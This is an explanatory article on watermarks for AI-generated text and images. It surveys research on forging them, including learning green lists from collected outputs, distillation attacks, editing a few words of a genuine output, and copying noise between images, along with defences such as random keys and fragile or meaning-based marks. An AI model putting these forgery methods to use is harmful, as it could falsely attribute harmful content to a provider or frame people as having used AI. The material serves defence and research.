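# Preventing forgery and spoofing of watermarks on AI-generated content

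## What a watermark shows and how it can be forged

A watermark on AI-generated text is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Readers cannot see it, but someone who holds a secret key can test for it. The provider, meaning the company or group that runs the model, adds the pattern as the model generates text, and a detector later checks whether a text carries that provider's mark. Providers hide similar marks in images and audio. The purpose is attribution, since a school or a newsroom may want to know whether a passage came from a particular company's model.

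A provider could also identify its model's text by storing everything the model writes and searching the store. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson allowed that high-stakes legal cases might need such a store, but objected that answering searches could reveal how other people use the model. Classifiers that look for typical AI phrasing need no help from the provider, but Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that they perform inconsistently and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. A watermark avoids these problems, but its detector only checks whether a text satisfies a secret rule, so anyone who can satisfy the rule gets a positive result. Forgery, or spoofing, means making content pass the detector although the provider's model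 did not produce it in that form.

### The green-list scheme

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, a score (the logit). A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to them. Watermarks act on that last step. The scheme that most later work starts from comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. In its keyed form, the software does the following for every token:

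1. It feeds the previous token and the secret key into a function whose output looks random.
2. It uses that output to split the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It turns the logits into probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

Step 3 multiplies the odds of each green token against each red one by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the green one's probability rises from 50% to 88%. A red token that had a 99.9% chance still has more than 99%. The watermark signal therefore comes mostly from places where several tokens are plausible. After "Barack" the next token will almost always be "Obama" whatever its colour, and a block of code or a memorised quotation may carry almost no signal.

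The detector does not need the model. With the key it rebuilds each green list from the preceding token and counts how many tokens fall on their lists. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit green with a share γ of tokens, give or take some luck, and the test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (g − γL) / √(Lγ(1−γ))

Here L is the number of tokens, g the number of green ones and γ the green share expected by chance. In a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, 50 green tokens would be expected by chance. If 90 are green, the numerator is 40 and the denominator is √37.5, or about 6.1, so z ≈ 6.5. That is far above the threshold of about 3.1 at which a detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 unwatermarked texts (its false positive rate).

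Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 4, which corresponds to about 3 false alarms in 100,000. They tested their detector on roughly 500 watermarked passages of about 200 tokens each, generated by a small open model. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, it caught 99.4% of these passages and flagged no human text.

The formula assumes that each token is an independent draw, but real text repeats itself. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one chance result. Counting each word pair only once fixes this. It also blocks the easiest forgery, which is to find one green pair and repeat it.

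### Watermarks that change only the source of randomness

Green lists change the model's probabilities and therefore slightly change what it writes. The schemes in providers' products leave the probabilities unchanged on average and replace only the random numbers used to choose each word. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2, 2026), which describes the company's own watermark, explains the principle with coin tosses. A secret seed generates a sequence of heads and tails that looks fair to anyone who doesn't know the seed. Anyone who does can reproduce the sequence, and an ordinary coin would match twelve given tosses only about once in 4,000 attempts.

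Aaronson proposed a text version of this in 2022 while working with OpenAI, where an engineer built a prototype. Researchers now call it the Gumbel-max method. A keyed function of the last few tokens assigns each candidate token v a number r_v between 0 and 1. The software then picks the candidate with the largest r_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the model's probability for v (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026, *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*).

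Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. If the key yields 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey", the two values come to 0.32 and 0.57, and "grey" wins. With different preceding words, the key might yield 0.7 and 0.6, and then "overcast" wins. Over many such contexts, "overcast" wins 60% of the time, matching the model's probability. This happens because −ln(r_v)/p_v behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p_v. The rule picks the word whose event comes first, and each word's event comes first with probability p_v.

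Winning tokens tend to have high numbers, so the detector tests for high numbers by summing −ln(1 − r) over the tokens of a text, where r is each token's number. In unwatermarked text each term averages 1, so a 200-token passage scores around 200 and exceeds about 247 only one time in a thousand.

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The software draws a batch of candidate tokens from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In each round, a different function gives every candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher value wins the match, with ties broken at random, and the last survivor becomes the next token. The functions depend on the key and the preceding four tokens. The experiments mostly used 30 rounds. To check a text, the detector averages the 0s and 1s that these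 functions assign to its tokens. The average is about one half for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text.

When each match has two candidates, both are equally likely to win on average across the random seeds, so the watermark preserves the model's probabilities. Matches with more candidates strengthen the watermark but distort the text. Google chose the two-candidate setting for its Gemini chatbot after a live test on about 20 million responses, in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates barely changed.

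OpenAI's method, textGrain, falls between the two families. Xiang Li, first author of its technical report, gave a simplified example to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article in the newspaper China Science Daily. Two words start out equally likely. Half of all keys raise the first word's probability to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average across keys stays at 50%, but the model can still choose either word under any one key. Gumbel-max, by contrast, always gives the same token for the same context, probabilities and key. The randomness that textGrain keeps can make its mark harder to detect after editing. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that in the method's basic setting, some heavily edited texts exist in which a Gumbel-max mark remains detectable and a textGrain mark does not.

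A watermark that leaves word choice undistorted on average protects the quality of the text, but it doesn't prevent forgery. For a fixed key and context, word choice is still skewed, because the detector relies on that skew. Dathathri and colleagues themselves list spoofing among the limitations of such watermarks.

### What the false positive rate leaves out

The z-test tests the hypothesis that the text was written without knowledge of the red-list rule. A z of 6.5 is overwhelming evidence against that hypothesis, but much weaker evidence that the provider's model wrote the text, because a forger who has worked out part of the rule also writes with knowledge of it. The rate of 1 in 1,000 applies only to text written without that knowledge, so it doesn't limit how often forged text passes.

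A forger can pass the detector with only partial knowledge of which tokens are green. In the 200-token example, a text needs 69 green tokens to reach the threshold, only 19 more than expected by chance. Suppose a forger's guesses raise the green share from 25% to 35%. At 200 tokens, that gives z ≈ 3.3, just above the threshold. At 800 tokens, it gives z ≈ 6.5, the same score as the genuine passage, because z grows with the square root of the length. Raising the threshold from 3.1 to 4 cuts false alarms by a factor of about thirty, but this forger can still pass by writing 300 tokens instead of 180.

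Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that a key holder can assign a probability that Claude, the company's model, generated a text. The test alone cannot supply that probability, because it also depends on how many of the texts are forgeries, which nobody knows in advance for a real batch. In an invented batch of 10,000 texts, the model wrote 1,000, honest people wrote 8,900, and 100 are forgeries. The detector flags 900 of the model's texts, 9 of the honest people's texts, and 80 of the forgeries. It therefore attributes 89 texts to the model wrongly, and its stated error rate accounts for only 9 of them.

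A forger without the key has two main routes. One is to collect many watermarked outputs, estimate the rule from them, and write new text that follows it (watermark stealing). The other is to change a few words in a single genuine output so that its meaning changes but the watermark is still detected (piggyback spoofing). The second route requires no knowledge of the rule, but the output must have more green tokens than it needs to pass. The passage with 90 green tokens can lose 21 of them and still pass.

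### Who a forgery harms

Forged watermarks most obviously harm the provider. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, describe an attacker who generates harmful text with another, poorly safeguarded model and adds the stolen watermark, which incriminates a company whose model never wrote the text. Milis and colleagues also describe inserting a name into a defamatory sentence and faking evidence of compliance with marking rules. If forgeries become common, a provider could also dismiss its model's real harmful output as fake.

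People can also be falsely accused of using AI on work they wrote themselves. Jovanović and colleagues also had their attacker paraphrase an existing unwatermarked text while adding the mark. Someone could do this to an essay and present the altered version as proof that its author had used AI. An accuser may not need to forge the mark, because running a stranger's article through Claude could produce a genuine one. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the watermark, because Claude chooses every word, and that the mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

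The third possible victim is a user. Some research schemes encode a customer's identifier in the watermark, so a forger who copied the mark could falsely link a text to that customer. The watermarks now in the largest products avoid this. Anthropic states that neither its mark nor its key contains information about users, and 樊 reports that OpenAI's detector returns only whether it found an OpenAI watermark.

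### From research problem to deployed systems

In early 2024, Jovanović and colleagues knew of no deployed watermark on language-model text and concluded that nobody could yet abuse their attack in practice. That October, Google reported that it was using SynthID-Text in Gemini. Researchers had begun to treat watermark security as a field of its own by April 2025, when a workshop at ICLR (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, covered generative-AI watermarking. Its call for papers listed adversarial attacks, advanced threat models, publicly detectable watermarks and zero-knowledge watermarking, which aims to prove that a mark is present without revealing the key.

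Then European law required text marking. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) traces Anthropic's plan to a help-desk article of August 10, 2026. Four days later, the company confirmed that it uses a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists text watermarks for models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, worldwide, including access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic warns on the same page that a detected mark "is not fully conclusive". Its examples are ordinary use, such as proofreading, and later changes to marked content. They don't include text that someone built from scratch to make the detector find a mark.

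OpenAI followed on October 5 with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* reports that API customers could opt in at once and that watermarks on ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU were to follow within weeks. OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, ten times the rate in the worked example. A threshold that lenient also makes forgery easier. Milis and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, say that Meta's TextSeal is also in production.

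A European Commission (2026) study of ways to mark AI text included how hard a mark is to learn and forge in its definition of reliability. Outsiders can now test this difficulty, since anyone with a Claude or Gemini account can collect large amounts of watermarked text.

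## Testing whether a watermark can be learned from outputs

A green-list watermark makes some tokens more common after a given context, and anyone who collects enough output can measure the difference. With the earlier settings of γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, if green tokens initially hold a quarter of the probability at some step, the watermark makes each green token about 2.8 times as likely and each red token about 0.4 times as likely. A forger without the key can measure how often a token follows a context in the provider's text, divide that by its frequency after the same context in ordinary text, and treat a high ratio as a sign that the token is green there.

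### Estimating the rule by counting

Jovanović and colleagues automated this in 2024. Their attacker sends ordinary prompts to the watermarked model and the same prompts to an open model, whose answers serve as unwatermarked text for comparison. The attacker then scores each token in each context. The score is zero if the token is no more common in the watermarked text. Otherwise it rises with the ratio of the two frequencies, up to a cap that keeps a few unusual counts from dominating. To write a forgery, the attacker runs the open model and raises each token's logit in proportion to its score, much as the provider's software raises green tokens. The attacker needs no detector and, after the initial queries, no further access to the provider's model.

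The method needs a lot of data when the green list depends on several tokens. In SelfHash, the green-list variant its designers recommended, whether a candidate token is green depends on the three preceding tokens and the candidate itself. Even a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows a trillion three-token contexts. The attacker's 30,000 responses, of up to 800 tokens each, contain at most 24 million tokens, so the attacker sees most contexts once or never.

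In SelfHash, a candidate token's colour depends on the candidate and at most one of the three tokens before it. The scheme gives every token a fixed number, finds the smallest number among these four tokens, and combines it with the key and the candidate's own number. If "river" has the smallest number in "the river was", then "wide" has the same colour there as after any other three tokens in which "river" has the smallest number. The attacker can therefore pool the counts from all contexts that share the same lowest-numbered token.

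The attacker doesn't know the numbers but can infer which token decides. If "river" decides, scores for contexts that contain both "river" and "was" will be closer to the scores for "river" alone than to those for "was" alone. When Jovanović and colleagues left out the partial contexts, their success rate fell from around 80% to below 50%, measured at a false positive rate of one in a million.

The attack targeted Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and used Mistral-7B to generate the forgeries. The 30,000 queries would have cost about $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, and 10,000 worked nearly as well. A forgery counted as successful only if the detector flagged it at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and GPT-4 rated its quality at least 6.5 out of 10. Against the SelfHash watermark, 80–86% of forgeries succeeded on creative-writing and book-report prompts. The rate was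 just as high for harmful requests, at 83–87%, although the attacker had learned the watermark's rule from harmless text and the larger target model refused all of those requests. When the attacker added the watermark by paraphrasing existing text, at least 74% of attempts succeeded.

A variant called SUM combines all three preceding tokens, which makes partial contexts much less useful to an attacker. The attack's success rate fell to 54–77%. However, SUM is less robust to edits, because changing one token can also change the colours of the next three. An ordinary paraphrasing tool removed the SUM mark from 71–92% of long texts, compared with 0–3% for SelfHash.

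These results come from open models with a strong watermark. Jovanović and colleagues set δ to 4, which multiplies the odds of a green token by about 55, compared with 7.4 at δ = 2. The larger bias is easier to measure.

### Learning the mark by training a model

Instead of counting, a forger can also train a model on the watermarked text (distillation), which doesn't require knowing which preceding tokens the scheme uses. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu et al., 2024) showed that a model trained on a watermarked model's outputs can learn to produce watermarked text without any special step for choosing words.

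An, Park and colleagues (2025) turned the effect into a stronger attack in *DITTO*. Training on another model's text changes a model's style and knowledge as well as its word preferences, so they first isolate the watermark. They subtract the original model's logits from the trained model's and average the differences over the training text, both overall and after particular short sequences. Differences that come from the content tend to cancel out, leaving the watermark's consistent bias. The attacker amplifies that bias and adds it to the original model's logits during generation. With about 10,000 outputs from Llama 3 models, 51–97% of the forgeries passed a green-list detector at a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

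An and colleagues also tested SynthID-Text, and 80–87% of their creative-writing forgeries passed as watermarked. On book reports, only 1–8% did, hardly more than the 2–3% for models not exposed to watermarked text. A forger can therefore sometimes learn this kind of watermark from watermarked outputs, but that success doesn't carry over to other kinds of writing.

Developers commonly train models on other models' outputs, and a model can inherit a watermark this way without anyone intending it. An and colleagues tested this on models they had trained on watermarked text and not manipulated further. The ordinary detector flagged 19–90% of these models' texts for the green-list mark and 3–36% for SynthID-Text. A provider relying on the detector would wrongly attribute the flagged texts to its own model.

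The true rates are probably lower. These models trained only on watermarked text at this stage, whereas a developer would usually mix it with other data. The detector also flagged 1–10% of the texts from models that had no exposure to the watermark, although its nominal false positive rate was 0.1%. The held-out test set had only 100 texts, too few to check a rate that low.

### The tests of 2026

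Three 2026 studies tried other ways of learning a watermark. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues returned to counting, but their forger doesn't know which preceding tokens affect the watermark. The forger keeps separate counts for every possible combination of token positions and, at each step, uses the set of counts that best fits the model's candidate next words.

In *RLSpoofer*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) needed only 100 pairs of texts to train small models to imitate a watermark. Each pair contained an unmarked text and a watermarked model's paraphrase of it. The small models learned to paraphrase by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns from the scores they receive. A word scores well if it fits the watermarked version better than the unmarked one, and its score counts for more where several other words would also work. The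 paraphrase must also keep the original text's meaning.

*MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common test bench for existing attacks. DE-MARK, the forgery attack that did best on it, sends the model specially built prompts and works out the green list from the candidates the model favours.

| Study | Watermark | Watermarked texts used | Successful forgeries | What counted as success |
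|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Green list | 10,000 | 36–48% | Passed at a 1% false positive rate |
| | Unbiased (preserves probabilities on average) | 10,000 | 18–20% | Same |
| | SynthID-Text | 10,000 | 4–13% | Same |
| Huang and colleagues | Four green-list variants | 100 | 50–58% | Passed and kept the meaning |
| | Permute-and-flip (changes the sampling step) | 100 | 29–62% | Same |
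| | PMark (works on the meaning of sentences) | 100 | 30–36% | Same |
| Li and colleagues, using DE-MARK | Green list | Repeated queries | 98–100% | Passed |
| | | | 47–64% | Passed and met a quality threshold |

How often forgeries succeed depends heavily on the test conditions. When Zhang and colleagues reran the 2024 counting attack on a green-list mark, only 6–19% of its forgeries passed, even at the more lenient false positive rate of 1%. In tests by An and colleagues, 4–28% passed at a rate of 0.1%. The original study used three times as many outputs as Zhang and colleagues, and its forgeries were more than twice as long, at about 450 tokens instead of 200. Requiring readable text matters as much, since it disqualifies up to half of DE-MARK's forgeries.

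Huang and colleagues' result against permute-and-flip is striking because plain distillation on 10,000 pairs had succeeded only 6–9% of the time against the same watermark. The result is also unstable, since their best forger's success rate fell from about 61% to 25% when they increased the training set from 100 to 200 pairs. They don't give the detector's false positive rate in the main text, so their figures can't be compared directly with the others.

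SynthID-Text held up best against counting, probably because it preserves the model's probabilities on average and uses the four preceding tokens. Zhang and colleagues' tests on green lists show how much the number of preceding tokens can matter. They measured how often a forged text scores higher than an ordinary one, where 50% means the forger has learned nothing. Forged texts scored higher 86–91% of the time when the list depended on one, two or three preceding tokens, and 61% of the time when it depended on four.

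None of these studies attacked the watermark on Claude, Gemini or any other company's live service. The researchers watermarked open models with their own keys, and Zhang and colleagues took their version of SynthID-Text from an open toolkit. Their low forgery rates are mildly reassuring about the schemes behind Claude and Gemini, but a company's settings may differ, and a determined forger could collect far more than 10,000 outputs. To test a live service properly, outsiders would also need the company's detector to score their forgeries.

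### Looking for traces of a learned forgery

A forger who learned the watermark rule from samples knows it better in some contexts than in others. The counting attack gives tokens a score of zero in contexts the forger has hardly seen, so the forged text should favor green-list tokens mostly after common word sequences. The provider's software has the key, so it can apply the list equally well in every context.

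*Discovering Clues of Spoofed LM Watermarks* (Gloaguen et al., 2024) presents statistical tests for the traces that a forger's incomplete knowledge of a watermark leaves in spoofed text. A provider can run such a test on texts that have already passed the detector. The test must allow for an uneven signal in genuine text too, since predictable phrases carry little signal whoever writes them. It works better on long texts, because short ones contain few of the rare contexts that the forger hasn't learned. A forger who collects more outputs learns more of those contexts, which should make the traces fainter.

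### Drawing a key at random for each output

Another defence is to make the collected samples less useful. A provider could change its key after a certain number of outputs, but the right number is unclear, and the detector would have to keep testing for every old key. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) propose a fixed pool of r keys instead. For each query, the software picks one key at random and watermarks the output with it. The detector tests a text against all r keys and accepts it only if exactly one matches. It treats a text with no matches as not the provider's, and a text with two or more as a forgery.

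The rule works because a forger who can't tell which key produced which output learns from a mixture. Suppose there are four keys, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 as before. A token that is green under only one key is 2.8 times as common as usual in a quarter of the outputs and 0.4 times as common in the rest. These effects cancel, so the token appears at its usual rate in the pooled text. A token that is green under two keys is about 1.6 times as common as usual. The tokens that stand out are therefore green under several keys, and a text full of them tends to match several keys.

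In Aremu and colleagues' tests on green-list marks, up to 87% of harmful forgeries passed when the provider used a single key. With four keys, the rate fell to as low as 1%. These are the highest and lowest figures across their tests, so the typical improvement is smaller.

They also derive a limit on the forger's success. Suppose a forgery matches each key with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it matches exactly one is

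rp(1−p)^(r−1)

With four keys, a forger whose texts match each key 90% of the time passes in only 0.4% of attempts, because nearly every text matches several keys. A weaker imitation passes more often, and with r keys the chance is highest when a text matches each key with probability 1/r. That maximum is (1 − 1/r)^(r−1), or 42% for four keys, and it replaces a smaller upper limit of 1/r, or 25%, from an earlier version of the paper. The new limit holds however many outputs the forger has collected, but it is loose, and adding keys hardly helps because the limit never falls below about 37%.

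The result depends mostly on the assumption of independence. A forger who can sort the outputs by key can learn from one key's outputs, imitate that key alone and pass far more than 42% of the time. An earlier version of the paper tested this by giving the attacker outputs labelled with their keys, which it used to learn how to sort others. With 100 labelled outputs per key, 6% of the forgeries passed. With 500, 59% passed, and with 5,000 the rate levelled off at 65%, probably because the attacker still assigned some outputs to the wrong key. A real forger would have to group the outputs without labels, which is harder when the watermark distorts the text less.

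Jovanović and colleagues had already attacked a server that switched keys between responses, and 78–81% of their forgeries succeeded with three keys and 68–73% with four. With four keys, the attacker still had about 7,500 outputs per key, not far below the 10,000 beyond which more outputs helped little. The team suggests that the signals learned from different keys mostly concern different word sequences, so they don't cancel each other out. Their setup didn't reject texts for matching more than one key, but a detector that required exactly one match would often reject a text that combined those signals.

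The rule also causes problems for honest users. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, a detector with four keys must limit the rate for each key to about 0.25%. This requires a higher threshold, which makes it easier for edits to destroy a genuine watermark. Documents that combine several outputs are a bigger problem. If two 200-token passages like the one in the earlier example, each with z ≈ 6.5, are generated under different keys and then joined, the result has z ≈ 4.6 for both keys. The detector reports a forgery even though the provider's model wrote every word. With four keys, two outputs have different keys three times out of four. The provider could test each passage separately, but only if it knew where one ends and the next begins. Aremu and colleagues do not analyze such partial attribution.

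Random keys also do nothing against piggyback spoofing, because the altered text still matches exactly one key.

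## Tying a watermark to the content it marks

Piggyback spoofing requires editing only one genuine output, because providers want watermarks to survive editing so that people can't erase them by swapping a few words. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) call a watermark robust if every text within a certain number of edits of a genuine output is still detected as watermarked with high probability. This includes texts in which someone has added an insult or deleted a "not".

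### Editing a genuine output

The earlier passage of 200 tokens, 90 of them green, would still pass as watermarked after a lot of editing. Suppose each green list depends on the previous token, and a forger replaces 20 tokens scattered through the passage. This randomises the colours of the replacements and of the tokens right after them, 40 in total, of which about 10 will be green. The other 160 keep their green share of 45%, or 72 tokens. The expected count falls from 90 to 82 and z from 6.5 to about 5.2, still far above the threshold of 3.1. The forger could replace about 50 tokens, a quarter of the passage, before the expected count dropped to the 69 needed to pass.

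When the green list depends on more of the preceding text, each edit weakens the watermark more. With four preceding tokens, each replacement affects five positions, and 20 replacements lower z to about 3.3. But three replacements still leave it at about 6.0, and changing three words is often enough to reverse a claim.

Pang and colleagues tested such small edits on a green-list watermark. They generated texts of up to 200 tokens with Llama-2-7B and asked GPT-4 to make each text inaccurate or reverse its meaning by changing fewer than three words. Of the edited texts, 94.17% had a z-score above 4. The team read a random sample of 100 and judged 92 to be fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original. In one of the paper's examples, the edits to a short biography of Alan Turing changed the dates and his nationality and added an interest in musicology, and the z-score stayed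 at 5.98.

They also tested three watermarks by inserting toxic words at random positions in watermarked text. They could add toxic words equal to more than 20% of the median text's original length, and it would still pass as watermarked. OpenAI's moderation model, which checks text for policy violations, then typically flagged the result with a confidence above 0.8, compared with about 0.01 before. Few readers would believe that a chatbot had written such text, but an automated system that combines a watermark detector with a content filter might well log it as a harmful output.

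A stricter threshold helps little because the altered text scores almost as high as the original. Pang and colleagues conclude that a robust watermark shouldn't be the only proof of authenticity, and suggest combining it with a fragile mark based on a digital signature.

### Detecting any change to the wording

To sign a message digitally, an author uses a private key to compute a string of bits from the message. Anyone can check the string with the matching public key, and the check fails if the message has changed. *Bileve* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) hides such a signature in the text itself. It signs the first 44 tokens and spreads the signature's 256 bits over the next 256 tokens, one bit per token. For each bit, it ranks the candidate tokens, mainly by the model's probabilities, and picks the highest-ranked one that a fixed function maps to that bit. A sequence of random numbers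 also influences the ranking slightly, which leaves a second, statistical mark that survives editing.

If the signature is invalid, the detector looks for the statistical mark. Finding it means that the model wrote the text and someone changed it later, while its absence suggests another source. If the signature is valid, the detector normally attributes the text to the model. A provider that still finds the content suspicious can test each segment for the statistical mark. A weak mark in one segment suggests that someone swapped in words with matching bits there. If no segment stands out, the model probably wrote the harmful text, and its safeguards need work.

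Zhou and colleagues edited 10% of the tokens in outputs from OPT-1.3B, a small open model. Bileve, which combines a signature with a statistical mark, still traced at least 99.8% of the texts to the model with no false positives, while a signature alone traced none.

But the signature protects the later tokens poorly. About half of all words map to any given bit, so a forger changing one word after the first 44 tokens can choose from many replacements that keep the signature valid. The segment test should catch such swaps, but Zhou and colleagues demonstrated it on only one example, and a provider would run it only on a text it already doubted.

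Bileve's signature check can also fail on text that nobody has edited. In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Bileve's official code and found invalid signatures on 91.1% of unmodified texts. Bileve signs the sequence of tokens, but software that reads the finished text may split the same words into different tokens. When the team checked the stored tokens instead, every signature was valid.

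The texts also had a perplexity of 62.2, about six times that of Feng and colleagues' own scheme. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and a high value often indicates awkward writing. Zhou and colleagues had also measured higher perplexity than with an ordinary watermark, but reported that human evaluation showed no noticeable loss of quality.

Feng and colleagues' scheme, Cocktail, replaces the signature with a second statistical mark. It uses the same kind of tournament as SynthID-Text and divides the 30 rounds between two keys. The winning values depend on the candidate and one preceding token in the robust mark's rounds, and on the candidate and all the preceding text in the fragile mark's rounds. A changed word therefore disturbs the robust mark at two positions and the fragile mark from that word to the end. The detector reports the text as intact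 if it finds both marks, as tampered if it finds only the robust one, and as unwatermarked if the robust mark is missing.

Cocktail computes both marks from a cleaned-up version of the text to avoid false alarms over changes readers can't see. In a test that replaced 30% of eligible letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, the detector still attributed every text to the model and wrongly reported tampering in 1% of them.

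With the detector set to misjudge 1% of intact texts, Cocktail caught 89.5–100% of tampered ones, while none of the four ordinary watermarks in the comparison caught more than 23.1%. Providers can choose how to divide the rounds between robust and fragile ones. With an equal split, the detector caught at least 98% of tampered texts but recognized only 79–82% of paraphrased texts as the model's. With four robust rounds for each fragile one, it recognized 83–92% of paraphrased texts, but the lowest tamper-detection rate fell to 89.5%.

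These tests edited text more heavily than piggyback spoofing requires. The team replaced 5% or 10% of tokens at random, or had a model reverse a text's sentiment by changing up to 5–30% of its words. If someone changes 15 random tokens out of 300, the first change falls at about token 19 on average, and nearly all the text after it loses the fragile mark. But a forger who changes one word in the last sentence leaves most of that mark in place, so the detector would probably report the text as intact. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest scoring the end of a text separately, but leave that to future work.

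Cocktail also can't distinguish a corrected typo from a reversed claim, since both change the wording. Its fragile mark depends on everything from the beginning of the output, so if a newspaper accurately quoted only the third paragraph, the detector would probably report tampering. A fragile mark that depended on just the previous 200 characters would recover partway through a long quotation, but in the team's tests it caught only 88% of tampering, and a version that used 40 characters caught 7%.

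### Making the mark depend on meaning

To tolerate harmless edits, a detector has to respond to changes in meaning and ignore changes in wording. In *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive a single green list for a whole text from its meaning. They trained a neural network to produce similar lists for a text and its paraphrase, but a very different list if someone reverses the sentiment or inserts hate speech.

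The model first writes an answer without a watermark, and a network turns that answer into a "green list" of words. The model then paraphrases the answer, favoring words on the list. The detector has only the finished text, so it computes the list from that. If a forger has reversed the text's meaning, the detector gets a different list and should no longer find the watermark.

Liu and colleagues measured how often a watermarked text scored higher than an unmarked one, where 50% is no better than chance. The figure was 96–99% before editing. It fell to 29–38% after edits that reversed the sentiment and to 19–34% after edits that inserted hate speech. The four watermarks they tested for comparison stayed at 90–100% after both attacks. The network needs the whole text as input to produce this drop. A version that used only the preceding words did much worse when the forger edited only the second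 half.

Harmless paraphrasing also weakened the mark, lowering the figure to 67–81%. An ordinary green-list scheme did about as badly, at 67–78%, so the protection against spoofing did little to reduce robustness. But a detector would still miss many honestly reworded texts.

The network also captures only a narrow part of meaning. Liu and colleagues started from a model built to classify the sentiment of tweets, and tested the kinds of change they had used in training. The edits to Turing's biography change facts but hardly affect the tone, so they might leave the green list almost unchanged. When the defence works, the detector finds no watermark, whereas Cocktail's detector would give the provider evidence that someone had altered its model's text, which is more useful to a company facing a false accusation.

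### Carrying a mark from one image to another

A forger can move an image's watermark to entirely new content. A diffusion model, which many image generators use, starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. Some providers put the watermark in that starting noise. For example, a key might determine which of the noise's numbers are positive and which negative. To check an image, the provider runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then tests it with the key.

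Only the last of those steps requires the key. Anyone with a suitable diffusion model can run it backwards on a marked image to recover an approximate copy of the marked noise. In *Reject and Report*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a forger can use this copy. The forger can generate a new picture from it with a different prompt (reprompting), which could link the provider to a violent or defamatory image. They can also slightly alter a real photograph until running the model backwards on it yields the marked noise (imprinting), which makes the photograph appear AI-generated.

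Cryptography alone doesn't stop a forger from copying a watermark from one image to another. The PRC watermark, named after the pseudorandom code it uses, gives every image a new pattern that nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish from ordinary noise. Averaging many images therefore doesn't reveal how the patterns are generated, but a forger can still copy the whole pattern from a single image.

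Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CSGuard*, try to make the backward process depend on a secret. At each step, a diffusion model has an estimate z of the finished image, in a compressed numerical form. From a certain step onwards, the software adjusts that estimate so that multiplying it by a secret matrix A always gives the same result y:

z′ = z − A⁺(Az − y)

Here A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, and z′ is the closest value to z that satisfies the condition. The software takes y from the image's own estimate at the step where the adjustments begin, which keeps them small and protects the picture's quality. A verifier who has the matrix applies the same condition when reversing the generation process to recover the noise, but a forger without the matrix can't do this and recovers the wrong noise.

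In Lai and colleagues' tests, the success rate of reprompting fell from 100% to 28.12%, and the detector still recognized every genuine image. The remaining forgeries succeeded even though the assumed attacker knew neither the provider's model nor the details of its watermark.

Wang and colleagues instead record what the image shows. The PRC watermark uses only the signs of the noise's numbers, which leaves their sizes free to carry other information. Their system, Tripwire-WM, works in four steps:

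1. It generates a draft image from noise with the watermarked signs.
2. A secret neural network reduces the draft's content to 128 bits.
3. The software encodes those bits in the sizes of the numbers. Depending on the bit, it either keeps a size or swaps it for its mirror image in the distribution, so that a value at the 10th percentile becomes one at the 90th.
4. It generates the final image from the same signs and the new sizes.

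The software scrambles the bits with a random key before it encodes them, so the sizes still look like ordinary noise. Wang and colleagues prove that adding the bits doesn't make the watermark detectable to people without the key.

A forger who copies the noise also copies the description of the original picture. The detector compares that description with the image it is checking and reports a forgery if they don't match. A forger could instead keep the signs of the noise values and replace their sizes, so when the detector can't read the description, it checks for traces of the provider's sizes. If it finds them, it labels the image unverified, since heavy compression or filtering may have damaged the description. Otherwise it reports a forgery.

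Other defences either reject forgeries without reporting them or try to detect them with a check separate from the watermark. SemBind ties the signs to the image's content, so a forgery it catches looks like any unmarked picture, and the provider never learns about the attack. G-Cos and L-SPD measure how much the recovered noise differs from the original. PGID-F refines the estimate of the noise and flags an image if its watermark then disappears. Wang and colleagues compared all of these defences on prompts from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, against a forger who had the provider's image model.

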